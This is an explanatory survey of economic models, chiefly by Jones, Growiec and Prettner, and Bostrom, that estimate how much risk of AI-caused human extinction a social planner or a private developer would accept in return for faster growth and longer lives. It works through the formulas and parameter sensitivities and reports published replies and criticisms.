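# Private and socially optimal risk-taking in AI development: the economic models

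## What the models compare: the developer's choice and the planner's

Economists have only recently begun to model risk-taking in AI development. They ask how large a risk of global catastrophe, including human extinction, would be worth accepting in return for the gains from advanced AI. Some also ask whether the private companies that build AI would accept a larger risk than that. The risk is that people might create a system more capable than themselves whose goals do not match their own. The hoped-for gain is that the same kind of system could do research by itself and raise living standards far faster than any earlier technology.

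In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that the danger and the gains probably go together, because AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in a world where it also transforms the economy. He therefore puts both into a single decision, made by a social planner, an imagined person who counts everyone's gains and losses. Economists call the planner's choice "socially optimal" and use it as a benchmark for judging what firms choose for themselves.

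### One decision and two thresholds

In its barest form the decision is whether to deploy one system. With probability 1−δ the system works as hoped and brings large gains. With probability δ it kills everyone. Economists compare such gambles by expected utility: they give each outcome a number for how good it is, multiply the number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Write U₀ for the value of the future without the system and U_AI for the value of the future with it, if all goes well. Jones sets the value of death at zero. Deploying is then worth (1−δ)·U_AI, and the planner goes ahead if that exceeds U₀, which means as long as δ is below

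δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

This δ* is the planner's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the planner would still go ahead. In a made-up example where the future is worth 100 without the system and 125 with it, the threshold is 20 percent.

The threshold depends on what is at stake and how the decider values it, while the actual δ depends on the technology and is unknown. Jones calls his own yearly figures of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", and in the second half of his paper he instead computes thresholds that readers can compare with their own estimates. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Some models treat δ as a one-time risk and others as a yearly risk, which makes a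 large difference because a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about one in three over 40 years.

Rearranged, the threshold for any decider is δ* = G/(G+L), where G is what the decider gains if the system works and L is what the decider loses in a catastrophe. In the illustration, G is 25 and L is 100, which again gives 20 percent. The developer's threshold uses the developer's own gains and losses. Economists call the gap between the developer's threshold and the planner's a wedge.

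A developer's threshold differs from the planner's only if the developer's share of the gain differs from its share of the loss. Small size alone does not create a gap. If a company's owners received a thousandth of the world's gain and bore a thousandth of its loss, the company would have exactly the planner's threshold, because the thousandths cancel.

One common source of such a difference is an externality, a cost or benefit, such as pollution, that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the decider does not count. The owners of an AI company would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and they may well count their own deaths, but the company's accounts do not include the deaths of eight billion other people. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, each of whom would suffer a loss D in a catastrophe. Each rival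 counts only its own D, while the planner counts 2D, so both rivals deploy too early even though they fully account for the danger to themselves. Tan's thresholds are project values rather than probabilities. Each rival deploys once the project is worth enough, and the planner waits until it is worth more. A decider who requires less value for a given danger will also accept more danger for a given value, so a lower value threshold corresponds to a higher probability threshold.

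Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put into the firm, also reduces the developer's L. For example, if owners have invested $10 billion and their system does $500 billion of damage, the owners lose $10 billion and other people bear the remaining $490 billion. The rule matters most for disasters that courts and creditors survive, because after an extinction there would be nobody to sue under any liability law.

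### Utility and its ceiling

The sizes of U₀ and U_AI depend on how much good extra consumption does. Jones uses the utility function that is standard in macroeconomics, a formula that turns a person's yearly consumption c into a level of well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ is risk aversion, and it measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to a half when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2 and an eighth when γ is 3. It is called risk aversion because it also determines which gambles a person accepts. A person with γ = 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that will either double or halve their consumption for life, while a person with γ = 2 refuses it, even though it raises consumption by 25 percent on average.

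The constant ū ("u-bar") sets the baseline value of being alive. Jones needs it because he sets the utility of death at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term of the formula is negative, so without ū every life, however rich, would have lower utility than death. As consumption grows, that term shrinks towards zero, and utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would bring infinite utility. This matters because a limit on utility restricts how much AI can benefit a person through wealth alone.

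The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less the planner values well-being for each year of delay. A constant yearly utility u that lasts forever has a present value of u/ρ, or 100 years' worth of utility at a rate of 1 percent and 20 years' worth at 5 percent. In Jones's simplest model, the gain and the loss both last forever, so neither the discount rate nor the size of the population makes a difference, because each scales the gain and the loss equally. The discount rate matters when the gains build up over time or when AI lengthens lives. A yearly extinction risk of δ reduces the value of the future much as discounting does, from u/ρ to u/(ρ+δ). For example, if consumption is constant, a permanent extinction risk of 1 percent a year would halve the value of the future for a planner who discounts at 1 percent.

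### What a year of life is worth

Economists cannot observe ū directly, so they infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, expressed as the value of a statistical life. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The reduction would save one of them on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it, which is the value of a statistical life. The agency stresses that this is not what anybody would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Its default figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from a review of 26 studies, 21 of which examined how wages vary with job risk and five of which used people's stated preferences.

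From here Jones gets to the value of a year of life in three steps. He takes $10 million as the value of a statistical life for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. Spread over those years, it comes to about $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. In symbols,

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) ≈ 6

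The numerator of v(c) is the utility of being alive for a year at consumption c. Dividing by u′(c), the extra utility from one more dollar, converts that utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of the person's consumption. If every dollar added the same utility, v(c) would equal 1. It is higher because dividing by u′(c) values every dollar like the last one spent, but the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, add far more utility. Jones compares the difference to consumer surplus, the amount by which a purchase is worth more to the buyer than its price.

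v(c) converts extinction risk into an equivalent loss of consumption. At v(c) = 6, a 1 percent chance of losing the whole future is about as bad as a permanent 6 percent cut in consumption. Jones uses this conversion to weigh yearly growth against yearly extinction risk.

The estimate of 6 for v(c) still looks about right, because both of its inputs have risen since 2023. In his 2025 paper Jones puts consumption per person at $56,000, which with a $10 million life would lower v(c) to about 4.5. But $10 million is now low by official standards. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. Using the 2023 value with the 2023 consumption figure brings v(c) back to 5.9. However, in January 2026 the Environmental Protection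 Agency stopped putting a dollar value on avoided deaths in its analysis of new rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

The size of the risk is a more serious difficulty. The agency's page describes regulations that lower people's risk of death by up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and the estimates are based on how people behave towards risks of that size. The AI researchers' median answers are 50 to 100 times larger. In his 2023 paper, Jones uses the value of a statistical life only to set ū at today's level of consumption, then relies on the utility function instead of multiplying that value up to the larger risk. This is more defensible, but it makes the result depend more on γ, and studies of wages and workplace accidents can't show how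 people would feel about being ten times richer.

With v(c) fixed at 6 for the average American, each value of γ determines a value of ū. The illustrative figures below are calculated from Jones's formula, with today's consumption set at 1.

| Consumption | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
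| Without limit | No ceiling | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, a tenfold increase in consumption closes nine tenths of the gap between current utility and its upper limit, and unlimited wealth would raise utility by only a sixth. Suppose a system would immediately and permanently double everyone's consumption, which would otherwise stay constant. The planner's one-time threshold would be about 10 percent with γ = 1, just under 8 percent with γ = 2 and about 6 percent with γ = 3. The three thresholds differ much more when the promised gains are larger.

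The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, and faster when γ is higher. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises it from 6 to 13. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives on much higher living standards.

### Where the models come from

Jones's 2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), combined two lines of research that are older than the debate about AI. The first is a method for valuing lives, which Jones traces to Sherwin Rosen's work of 1988 and to later studies of health and longevity, some of them his own. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied value-of-life reasoning to human extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Jones credits Posner and Jason Matheny (2007) with arguing that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such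 risks. The second is growth theory, specifically models in which machines take over producing ideas and growth speeds up. Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, according to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*; he wrote the 2023 and 2025 papers before the move.

Most papers in this line model only the planner. For instance, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how much existential risk a "benevolent social planner" would accept for faster growth and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. Jones discusses developers mainly in an interview, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford. He says the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. This is a guess about temperament, and it conflicts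 with his own formula, in which wealth makes people more careful with their lives.

The developer's side therefore has to come from models of firms, races and regulation. These models usually represent the catastrophe as a single monetary loss, like Tan's D, rather than deriving it from the value of lives. Their thresholds are not on the same scale as those from Jones's model, so the direction of a gap between them is easier to establish than its size.

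In these models, the developer's choice can differ from the planner's for several reasons, one of which is that gains and losses are shared unequally. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), households may end up with a smaller share of a richer economy while AI owners get a larger one. Households that are risk-averse enough would veto AI development even when the winners gain enough to compensate the losers.

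Jones cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that society may do best to delay a transformative technology when its harms are not yet well understood and some of its costs are irreversible. A firm that expects to pay for only part of the damage has less reason to wait.

Competition can distort firms' choices even when they understand the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once enough firms are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental work, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. They do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci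 (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy too early even when they would have had the right incentives if they maximised their joint profit.

Differing beliefs instead change the estimate of δ that a developer compares with the threshold, and leave the threshold itself unchanged. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2 percent, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has repeatedly given 25 percent for the broader possibility that things go "really, really badly".

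## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth to a planner

Whether Altman's 2 percent would be an acceptable risk depends on the planner's threshold, which Jones works out in two models. In the simple model, the planner chooses how long to run an advanced AI before switching it off for good. In the richer model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and the danger comes all at once.

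### When to switch the AI off

In the simple model, Jones supposes that each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics short, he lets all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. T therefore measures how heavily the planner uses the AI more than it measures calendar time. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

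e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·e^(gT))

and the planner picks the T that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose the AI has already run for some time and the planner is considering one more year. The extra year would add g·c to each person's consumption, which is worth g·c·u′(c) in utility. It would also bring a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ·u(c) on average. The factor N/ρ multiplies both amounts and cancels out. The extra year is worthwhile as long as

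δ·u(c) < g·c·u′(c)

Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) turns the left side into δ·v(c), where v(c) is again the value of a year of life. The planner therefore stops when

v(c) = g/δ

The ratio g/δ stays the same however long the AI runs, but v(c) rises as people get richer. So a planner who starts the AI will eventually stop it, because people's lives become too valuable to keep risking.

In his main example, Jones sets g at 10 percent, five times the average US growth rate over the past 150 years, and δ at 1 percent a year, so g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, and the planner runs the AI until that value reaches 10.

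With γ = 1 and today's consumption set at 1, v(c) equals 6 + log c, so log c must rise to 4. That means consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The probability of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make everybody 55 times richer if humanity survives. Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870. He called the one-in-three result surprising in the SIEPR interview.

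With γ = 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner stops after four and a half years, accepting a 4 percent risk of extinction for a 57 percent rise in consumption.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ falls to 5. The planner then never starts, because the value of life today, v(c₀), is 6 for every γ. The highest yearly risk at which the planner would start is g/v(c₀) = 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. This limit doesn't depend on γ, which affects only how long the planner continues after starting.

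Small differences can change both decisions. If a year of life were worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6, as Jones's more recent consumption figure would imply, the highest risk at which a planner would start the AI would be 2.2 percent a year. A planner with γ = 1 facing a yearly risk of 2 percent would then run the AI for five years, at a total risk of nearly 10 percent.

A safer AI can also lead the planner to accept more total risk. With a yearly risk of 0.5 percent and γ = 1, the planner in Jones's formula runs the AI for 140 years, consumption rises more than a million-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk the planner accepts rises towards 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the yearly risk, because extra wealth soon stops being worth even a small danger.

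The simple model overstates the benefit of running the AI because it assumes that consumption stops growing once the AI is off. In an extension of Jones's model on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden (2024) lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is not running, and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. With γ just above 1, 10 percent growth while the AI runs and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner's best running time falls from 37 years to 15. Under some other assumptions, the planner no longer starts the AI.

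Ordinary growth lowers the risk a planner would accept, because a year of AI then adds only 8 percentage points to growth instead of 10, and because extinction would destroy a future that would have grown richer without AI. In an illustrative calculation with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the highest yearly risk at which the planner would start falls from 1.7 percent to about 0.6 percent. With ordinary growth, the same planner would refuse a yearly risk of 1 percent, so the simple model's 4 percent result for γ = 2 depends on the assumption that the economy would otherwise stagnate.

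### Why infinite wealth adds so little

In the richer model, consumption grows at 2 percent a year forever without AI. With AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows forever at a faster rate. The planner's threshold is again δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI. Jones considers growth of 10 percent a year and also a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. In his baseline, the planner discounts future well-being by 2 percent a year.

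| γ | Threshold with 10% growth | Threshold with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These thresholds assume that AI does nothing to lengthen people's lives, which would raise them a great deal.

The 7.1 percent figure can be worked out by hand, starting with the case where consumption would otherwise stay flat. With γ = 2, utility today is 6 and its ceiling is 7. Infinite consumption would permanently raise utility from 6 to 7, a gain of one seventh of the value of the resulting future, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to one in seven.

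But ordinary growth would close the same gap by itself, only more slowly. With γ = 2 and 2 percent growth, the distance between utility and its ceiling shrinks by 2 percent a year. If the distance stayed at 1 forever, its total discounted value would be 1/0.02 = 50. Because it shrinks, the total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. Half of the gain would have come without AI, so the threshold is

δ* = (1/7) × (1/2) = 1/14 ≈ 7.1%

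With the same numbers, the distance to the ceiling adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, under 10 percent growth, compared with 25 under ordinary growth and zero with infinite consumption. Growth of 10 percent therefore provides about two thirds of the gain from infinite consumption. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth would be "just as good as a singularity", which is a slight exaggeration when γ is 2 and a large one when γ is close to 1.

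With γ = 1.01, utility still has a ceiling, but the results look very different. The ceiling is 106, nearly 18 times today's utility of 6, and a singularity takes everyone there immediately, so the planner would accept a 93 percent chance of extinction. However, people would need about 10³⁰ times today's consumption to get even halfway to that ceiling. The 93 percent therefore depends on the utility of consumption at levels that have no practical meaning.

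When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and the threshold for a singularity is 100 percent, so the planner would take any gamble short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and considers it consistent with the many economic studies that concentrate on γ above 1. Rejecting an assumption because it leads to an absurd choice is reasonable, but anyone who does so is using a judgement about acceptable risk to choose γ, and cannot then present the resulting threshold as independent support for that judgement.

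### What the evidence says about γ

Economists estimate γ from people's choices, and the estimates vary a lot. The largest review, *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), covers 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. It finds that the values economists assume in their models are higher on average than the values they estimate from data. The published estimates are also too high, because some results are published more easily than others (publication bias). An earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, corrects for this bias and gives an average γ of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

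This range covers almost every result in Jones's tables. In his formula, the threshold extinction risk for accepting a singularity is 100 percent when γ is 1, 7.1 percent when γ is 2, and 0.4 percent when γ is 7. The review gives little reason to rule out γ = 1, so the high thresholds are harder to dismiss than Jones's preference for bounded utility suggests.

A middle value of γ is also common. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts measured γ at around 1.5 and adds that investors who act as if γ were 1 end up with very risky portfolios. Growiec and Prettner use 1.5 as their realistic case. Jones does not report results for 1.5, but his formula gives a threshold of about 10 percent with 10 percent growth and about 17 percent with a singularity. With 10 percent growth, the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 and 10 percent would both be just about acceptable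 to a planner with γ = 1.5, and neither would be acceptable to a planner with γ = 2. The evidence on γ is not precise enough to choose between 1.5 and 2.

Part of the difficulty is that γ in the standard formula measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, such as being poor now and rich later. Philip Trammell points out in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that people behave as if these were different numbers. They give up so much expected return to hold safer bonds instead of shares that γ seems high, but they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, as if γ were low.

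The planner's decision is a gamble, and it also requires comparing life today with life at a much higher standard of living. Growiec and Prettner warn that it is not obvious how people's willingness to accept uneven consumption relates to their caution about extinction, so their own results deserve "due caution." Estimates that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, like those in the review by Elminejad and colleagues, remove one source of confusion, but they still come from choices about money, not about human extinction.

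### Why another planner accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner's thresholds are far lower than Jones's, even though they use almost the same utility function. In their baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, whereas Jones's formula gives about 16 percent with the same values. Growiec and Prettner's limit rises to 45 percent with γ = 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent with γ = 2.

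The difference comes from how much each model assumes people value being alive. Jones sets this value to match what people pay to avoid danger. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum in their formula. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth around 430 years of consumption.

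People do not behave as if their lives were worth that much. If they did, employers would have to pay enormous premiums to fill mildly dangerous jobs. The 0.28 percent threshold is therefore too low for a planner who relies on the value of a statistical life. It would make more sense for a planner who believes that human extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, but Growiec and Prettner's formula does not include that belief.

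Jones's result depends on the value of life as well as on γ. With γ = 2, lowering the value of a year of life from 6 to 4.5 would raise the singularity threshold from 7.1 to 9.1 percent. With the value of life kept at 6, raising γ from 2 to 3 would lower the threshold to 2.6 percent. Economists disagree about both numbers, though they have much better data on the value of life than on γ at very high levels of wealth.

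### Goods that nobody can buy yet

The low thresholds for γ of 2 or more depend on a fixed upper limit on utility. Trammell argues that new kinds of goods raise this limit. He imagines a medieval society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a limit as people get more horses. But a middle-class person in a rich country today seems better off than anybody could be with any number of horses and nothing else.

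In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly across a range of L different products. The utility from each product has a ceiling, so the ceiling on total utility is L/(γ−1), and doubling the range of products doubles it. Only products that are different enough from the old ones raise the ceiling. A larger loaf of bread does not, because people could have bought two smaller loaves. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell writes that standard growth models "typically arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth".

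If AI created new kinds of goods, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept could rise a lot. For example, if γ is 2 and a singularity also raises the ceiling on utility from 7 to 8, that threshold rises from 7.1 percent to about 19 percent. This assumes that ordinary growth would have left the ceiling at 7.

Ordinary growth also brings new products, so AI should get credit only for the products that it adds or brings forward. Trammell suggests estimating the normal pace of new products from the difference between how people behave towards risk and how they save. In his model, people who expect to be richer still save, partly because they expect to have better things to buy. If γ were 2 in choices about risk but appeared to be 1 in choices about saving, and consumption grew by 2 percent a year, the range of products would be growing by 1 percent a year. He describes his ideas as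 preliminary and does not claim that new products explain the whole difference. There is no comparable way to estimate how many new kinds of goods a superhuman AI would invent.

### Invented inputs

Nobody knows how fast AI would make the economy grow or how likely it is to kill everyone. This is the main objection to both models, and Jones largely concedes it. He chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and his yearly risks are made up. harsimony argues that a model that depends on "fundamentally unknowable" features of the world after AI can still show which uncertainties matter most and which approaches are too sensitive to their inputs.

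Jones gives much the same reply. He writes that the working paper aims to show which economic forces matter, because the exact answer will depend on numbers that nobody can measure precisely. In the SIEPR interview, he warned against treating his results as predictions or recommendations.

This reply works better for some values of γ than for others. When γ is 2 or more, the planner hardly needs to know g, because even infinite growth raises the threshold no higher than 7.1 percent. A planner who thinks the actual risk is 10 percent can then reject the gamble without a growth forecast, as long as AI would not lengthen lives or raise the ceiling on utility. When γ is close to 1, the planner needs forecasts that nobody can make, because the threshold ranges from 35 to 93 percent depending on how fast the economy grows, and in the simple model doubling the yearly risk cuts the best running time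 from 40 years to zero.

Both models also assume that humanity would face no extinction risk without AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) begins with the claim that earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology have already raised that risk. A background risk acts like a higher discount rate, so adding one of 1 percent a year to Jones's baseline would raise the 7.1 percent threshold only to 8.6 percent, if AI left the background risk unchanged.

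*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives some reason to think that 10 percent growth was a generous choice. Jones still considers it quite possible that AI will speed up growth, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, to slow it down. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near that much more productive, because somebody still has to decide what the computer should calculate. Weak links may also make the dangers arrive earlier, since an AI that is superhuman only at writing software could already help an attacker damage the financial system.

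In the simple model, this means a lower g with δ the same or higher. If AI raised growth to 5 percent instead of 10, a yearly risk of 1 percent would give a g/δ ratio of 5, and the planner would never start. In the richer model with γ = 2, growth of 5 percent would lower the threshold from 4.9 to 3.2 percent.

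## How the value of lives, longer lives and future people changes the answer

So far the planner has weighed the risk of extinction only against extra consumption. An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year would probably also find new treatments for cancer and heart disease, so Jones runs his richer model again with an AI that also lengthens lives.

### Longer lives

Without AI, 1 percent of the people in the model die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. If AI succeeds, the death rate falls to 0.5 percent and life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The planner's thresholds then rise as follows.

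| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving mortality does far more for the threshold than infinite wealth does. The reason lies in the discount rate. Half of the baseline rate of 2 percent a year comes from deaths, because a person who may die next year has less future to enjoy. (The other half is impatience minus the birth rate.) Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent, which raises the present value of one unit of utility a year from 1/0.02 = 50 to 1/0.015, or about 67. So even if nobody became any richer, the planner would accept a risk of up to

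δ* = 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%

Faster growth adds only the last few points. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less as utility nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility, the same amount that extinction takes away for each year of life lost.

He assumes, rather than predicts, that mortality halves. In an illustrative calculation with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, an AI that prevented only a tenth of deaths, adding 11 years to life expectancy, would still raise the threshold from 4.9 to about 10 percent. If mortality halved, but only 20 years after the AI arrived, the threshold would be about 23 percent instead of 29 percent.

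### Planners who care more about the future

A planner who gives more weight to later generations discounts the future less. Jones represents this by lowering the part of the discount rate that excludes deaths from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. This part can be negative because he subtracts the birth rate, which gives more weight to a future with more people. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the threshold falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not change mortality, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halves it.

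The fall happens because AI only spares people the wait for ordinary growth to make them rich, and that wait is a smaller share of the whole future when the planner discounts less. If the discount rate, which now includes deaths, fell to zero, the planner would accept no extinction risk, even for infinite wealth. Jones likens this to the argument of *What We Owe the Future*, philosopher William MacAskill's book about the moral importance of future generations.

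Halving mortality has the opposite effect because it lowers the discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. One unit of utility a year then has a present value of 1/0.0005 = 2,000 with AI and 1/0.0055, or about 182, without it. The future with AI is worth eleven times as much, which justifies accepting up to a 10/11 (91 percent) chance of losing it.

The 91 percent threshold calls for caution because small changes in the reduced rate move it a lot. It would be 84 percent if the rate were −0.40 percent instead of −0.45, and 98 percent if the rate were −0.49 percent. The model also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. Much of the gain therefore comes from people who would exist only because of AI, rather than from longer lives for a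 given number of people.

To show that this doesn't drive his result, Jones describes a world where N people are born each year regardless of how long they live. Each of them lives LE years with the same utility u(c) in every year, and the planner does not discount. Welfare is then

W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. The example supports his claim that longer lives can justify a large risk without runaway population growth, but it also lowers the maximum acceptable risk from 91 to 50 percent.

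Even the 50 percent threshold depends on life expectancy never changing without AI. Suppose that humanity would last 10,000 years, and that ordinary medicine would double life expectancy after 200 years. AI would then lengthen lives only during the first 200 years, and the undiscounted planner's threshold would be 1 percent. A planner who cares equally about all generations should therefore accept a large risk for longer lives only if no other method, however slow, could achieve them.

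### Counting only the people now alive

People who will die within the next 200 years do not benefit from that kind of patience. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive today and leaves out future generations, an approach philosophers call "person-affecting". This surprised some readers, since Bostrom is known for arguing that extinction would be so bad largely because it would prevent future generations from existing.

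Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people that does what they want) would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching now raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

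The 97 percent limit comes from valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year. With a 3 percent discount rate, Bostrom's medium case, the same comparison gives a limit of about 44 percent.

Both figures also assume that people must launch now or never. If they can wait while researchers make the system safer, they should accept much less risk. Waiting one more year costs them about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, and in return the risk of the launch itself falls. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people now alive should launch when the risk has fallen to

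δ* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, they should launch when the risk falls to about 19 percent. If it removes half each year, they should wait until the risk is about 3.4 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, they would wait 9.4 years in the first case and 3.9 years in the second.

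The wait depends more on the speed of safety work than on other assumptions. For a starting risk of 50 percent that shrinks by 10 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 11.3 years with a 3 percent discount rate. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if extra years of life lose some of their value as they add up, it is 8.4 years. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

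Bostrom expects safety work to speed up briefly once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He says, however, that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

A planner who cares only about whether humanity survives would wait much longer, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. For this planner, the only danger in waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1 percent a year and safety work removed 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the planner would launch at a risk of about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent for people who consider only their own lives. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier timing model, similarly suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational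 gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, a published reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that most people don't want what the calculation assumes they want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone to agree would be too much to ask, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

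One further objection, raised in comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, is that people alive today also care about their children's futures and about whether the world goes on. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out what each part of a complicated ethics implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they served all possible future people. That is a fair description of most government budgets, but it does not show that citizens would be indifferent to extinction if they could live out their own lives happily.

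Another commenter pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, Bostrom's 97 percent limit would fall to about 49 percent.

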